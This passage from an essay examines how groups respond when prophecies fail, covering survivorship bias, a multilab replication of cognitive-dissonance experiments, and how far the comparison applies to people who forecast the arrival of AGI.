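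Groups whose prophecies fail usually decide that the event took place invisibly, which Melton calls spiritualization. The Universal Link, a network of spiritualist groups, had expected a visible revelation involving "nuclear evolution" by Christmas morning 1967. When none came, a member in Michigan explained that people had taken the words too literally. A year later she saw "ample evidence" of a great outpouring of cosmic energy. This claim could not be disproved, because only believers could detect the outpouring.

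Melton's account of Joanna Southcott's followers shows why a group might prefer to avoid dates. In 1814 Southcott, an English prophet aged 64, announced that she would give birth to a divine child. She had a false pregnancy and died soon afterwards. One disciple, George Turner, told the others that the child had gone straight to heaven, and most of them stayed. Turner then predicted that the child would return in 1820, and lost his credibility when it didn't. His rival John Wroe, who said that the return would follow an indefinite period of testing, took over many of the followers. Wroe had learned that a vague promise was safer to make, but that safety isn't evidence that the promise was true.

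According to Melton, Zygmunt identified three ways groups adapt when a prophecy fails. They admit they got the date wrong and set a new one, they blame some person or force for the delay, or they claim the prophecy came true at least in part. The political experts Tetlock studied, who had no prophet or rituals, used very similar defences, which suggests that these responses are not unique to religion.

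Dawson agrees with Melton that many groups survive failed prophecies, but he qualifies several entries in his table with "for a time" or "barely". Aphelis' *If six o'clock rolls around and there are no major earthquakes* quotes him as saying that the reasons for survival are "much more complicated than *When Prophecy Fails* implies".

*Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (Kelly, 2025) argues instead that the most common outcome of a failed prophecy is the end of the group, and that scholars have missed this because of survivorship bias. A group that vanishes within a few weeks leaves fewer members to interview and fewer pamphlets to read. In a hypothetical example, 100 groups each miss a date, and 70 collapse within a year. If scholars later hear about 80% of the survivors but only 10% of the groups that collapsed, they will study 24 survivors and seven failures. They will conclude that 77% of groups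 survive, when the true figure is 30%.

Kelly also disputes the cases themselves. He writes that, of the five groups Melton cited as survivors, two fell apart immediately, one lost many members, and nobody can verify what happened to another. He also found that Dawson had counted a Canadian group as a survivor although Dawson's own source described it as defunct. These errors are serious because the collection is so small.

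Part of the disagreement is about how long a group has to last to count as surviving. Dawson lists Martin's followers as surviving "for a time", while Kelly says they dissolved at once, though both are describing the same few weeks. The Millerites are even harder to classify. Melton mocks the book for claiming that they had virtually disappeared by 1845, because several million people now belong to churches that grew out of the movement, but Dawson lists them as surviving only "for a time". Researchers could settle much of this by deciding in advance what period to use and whether successor churches count.

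Neither side compares these groups with similar groups that made no failed prediction. Kelly cites a historian who observed that flying-saucer clubs of the 1950s came and went quickly, some within months. Martin's group might therefore have broken up by the summer of 1955 even if she had never predicted a flood. The group also had other troubles. Martin left Chicago because she feared confinement in a mental hospital, and a court took custody of the Laugheads' youngest daughter. Without a comparison group, it's hard to say how much of the collapse the missed date caused.

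Kelly found that groups that base a prophecy on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, fare better after it fails than groups that rely on one person's revelations. A disappointed Millerite could decide that William Miller had misread the Bible and still trust the Bible, but Martin's followers had no source except Martin. If the same holds outside religion, a failed forecast should do less harm to its community if it was based on a respected trend in computing than if it was based on a founder's intuition. People would blame the interpretation of the trend and still trust the trend. But they might do so whether or not the trend deserved their trust, so a forecasting community's survival is weak evidence of its accuracy.

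### Testing cognitive dissonance in the laboratory

Even if the Chicago study is worthless, people might change their beliefs to reduce dissonance. Psychologists have mostly tested this by asking students to write essays arguing for something they oppose. A student who feels free to refuse can't blame the experimenter for what she wrote, so the theory predicts that her opinion will move towards her essay. A student who is told to write the essay can blame the experimenter, so her opinion should move less.

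Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) reported the largest test of this prediction in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. They based it on a 1983 experiment with 30 students, where the reported effect was more than five times the average in social psychology. They recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. In most places the students had to argue for higher tuition fees, and most had given their opinion of the idea at least a week earlier.

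The researchers randomly assigned students to three groups. One group wrote in favour of the increase after an experimenter reminded them that they could refuse. Another wrote in favour without the reminder. The third could refuse but wrote about other policies the university might consider. The researchers had registered their design and main analyses in advance, and 3,822 students remained after exclusions.

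| Average answer | Argued for the increase, free to refuse | Argued for the increase, told to | Wrote on other policies, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the increase afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support since the earlier survey | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

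The reminder made students feel freer but made no detectable difference to their opinions. Whether or not they had a choice, students who argued for the increase became slightly less hostile to it than those who wrote about something else.

That smaller effect is compatible with dissonance, because arguing against their own view made students feel more conflicted. But they may instead have persuaded themselves while thinking up arguments. The students who felt most conflicted ended up supporting the increase less, which fits poorly with the idea that they changed their minds to relieve the discomfort.

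Critics replied that the experiment had not tested the theory properly. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) describes and answers their objections. Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that students in the "told to" group rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they may have felt free enough to experience dissonance too. Pauer and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that among students who argued for the increase, those who felt freer had changed their opinions more.

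The objection about freedom is the best of these, because an experiment can't show the effect of choice if everyone feels they have one. Sleegers and colleagues answered that the two groups clearly differed in how free they felt, and that researchers in nine earlier studies had reported even higher ratings in the low-choice group and still counted their results as support for the theory. They warned that the link between feeling free and changing one's mind might have another cause. For example, a student who strongly opposes higher fees may feel less free when arguing for them and also be less willing to change her mind.

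The critics also blamed the pandemic, nervous experimenters, long essays, and a short unrelated task that students completed first. Sleegers and colleagues responded that the effect should hardly ever appear in ordinary life if a short task can remove it, because people are almost always doing something beforehand. They also examined about a hundred earlier experiments and found a median of 13.5 people per group, when detecting an effect of average size for social psychology would take about 86. None of the experiments had a plan registered in advance.

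The replication tested only one method, and its authors don't claim to have disproved cognitive dissonance. Arguing for higher fees for a few minutes is also very different from losing a job over a prophecy. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a preprint, covers more demanding experiences and reports that military conscription and fraternity hazing don't produce the loyalty or self-justification that the theory predicts. It also cites the new work on failed prophecies, so that part is not independent support for Kelly.

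The evidence for cognitive dissonance, which some people use to explain AI forecasters' behaviour, is weaker than its fame suggests. Tetlock's interviews showed that forecasters do defend failed predictions, but great confidence beforehand, a faulty memory or an income that depends on the belief could also explain this.

### The comparison with AI forecasters

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the best-known version of the comparison in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He argued that Moravec, Kurzweil and others, in their popular books, promise much of what Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers promised, including an escape from a flawed world and new bodies that do not die. Beth Singler, an anthropologist who has done fieldwork among transhumanists and groups interested in superintelligence, describes both hope and despair in how they talk about the end of the world as we know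 it. Both scholars mainly compare ideas and feelings, so Kelly's findings do little to weaken the comparison, but we also can't use it to predict what AI forecasters will do when a date passes.

Yudkowsky has long rejected arguments that dismiss a claim because foolish people believe something similar, using the slogan "reversed stupidity is not intelligence". This is a sound reply to anyone who treats the resemblance between AI forecasters and prophetic groups as a refutation of the forecasts. But the forecasters might still respond badly when their predicted dates pass. Assessing that risk requires comparing the conditions under which the two groups make their predictions and hold on to them.

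Some AI forecasters state probabilities, which is the clearest difference from the failed prophecies. Martin told her followers that the flood would come on a particular day, so they had to explain why it didn't. Kokotajlo's median of 2028 already allowed for a later date. The difference disappears when AI forecasters don't give probabilities, as when Kurzweil says that AGI will certainly arrive by 2029.

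The two cases also differ in how much visible progress occurs between the dates. Nothing visible happened in 1954 to make a flood more likely in 1955. AI systems, by contrast, have passed many tests that they used to fail, and people who don't believe in AGI can check this. A forecaster who still expects AGI after a missed date may therefore have new evidence for her view. But the Universal Link's members also thought they saw progress after 1967. An AI forecaster can avoid their mistake by choosing beforehand what will count as progress. Altman's remark that AGI might have "whooshed by" resembles what Melton calls spiritualization, because Altman places the event in the past without saying how anyone could have noticed it.

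Membership is much more open in AI forecasting. Anyone can enter a forecast on Metaculus, and many who do have little contact with each other, so they can change their minds without losing friends. The book's condition of social support is easier to meet in closer circles, such as the mailing lists of the 1990s and the communities that grew out of them, where people may work, live and socialise with others who share their expectations.

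In a group with open membership, a missed date can raise the average confidence because the people who doubt most leave. Yudkowsky called this evaporative cooling in an essay that drew on *When Prophecy Fails*. Suppose four members of a group are 95% sure of a date and six are 50% sure, so the average is 68%. The date passes, the four fall to 85%, and the six fall to 20% and leave. The average among those who remain is 85%, although every person became less sure. This is arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on whether the book was right. Anyone who measures a community's response to a missed date should also follow the people who left.

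Outside critics reach AI forecasters more easily than they reached Martin's followers. Her group met in private homes, refused most interviews and heard mostly ridicule from outsiders. AI forecasters publish online, where critics such as Marcus and Brooks answer them by name. Some people who share their interests also check their predictions, as the LessWrong readers who graded Kurzweil's did. Criticism doesn't guarantee correction, though. Melton notes that an outsider has usually already rejected a group's whole outlook, which gives members a reason to discount that person's criticism of a date.

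Personal sacrifice was central to the book's theory, and Charles Laughead is the obvious example. He lost his job at a university health centre because he promoted the prophecy too aggressively, and he told Riecken that he had "cut every bridge". Most people who give a date for AGI have risked only some embarrassment. The comparison is closer for someone who has chosen a career, moved to another city or put off having children because she expects AGI soon. A long delay would be hard for her to accept, and if the theory is right, people like her should be the most reluctant to revise their dates. Researchers could test this by asking forecasters about such decisions before the dates pass. The literature on failed prophecies contains no such study, and the laboratory evidence gives little reason for confidence about what one would find.

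Laughead's belief cost him his salary, which is why his persistence seemed to need a psychological explanation. But an executive whose company raises money on the promise of AGI gains from the belief, so self-interest is enough to explain why she repeats it after a predicted date passes. The same is true to a lesser degree of researchers whose grants depend on AI being seen as urgent, and of critics who earn a living by saying that it isn't. The car companies that kept announcing new dates for driverless taxis are a better comparison for these people.

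The comparison with religion fits best for small, close groups whose members have made large sacrifices, rely on one leader, and give dates without probabilities or tests. It fits poorly for survey respondents, most forecasters on public platforms, and company leaders. Many people in AI fall somewhere in between, so calling the whole field a religion hides differences that would help predict how they will behave.

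Even if AI forecasters closely resembled the groups in this research, that would not show that their forecasts are false. It might be a reason to give less weight to what a group's members say, because people who need a belief are poor judges of whether it is true. But the event doesn't depend on who predicted it. The Baha'i sect was wrong that nuclear war would begin on 29 April 1980, and its members had no good evidence for the date. The United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless had thousands of nuclear warheads that day, and anyone who wanted to estimate the chance of war had to study those governments and their weapons.
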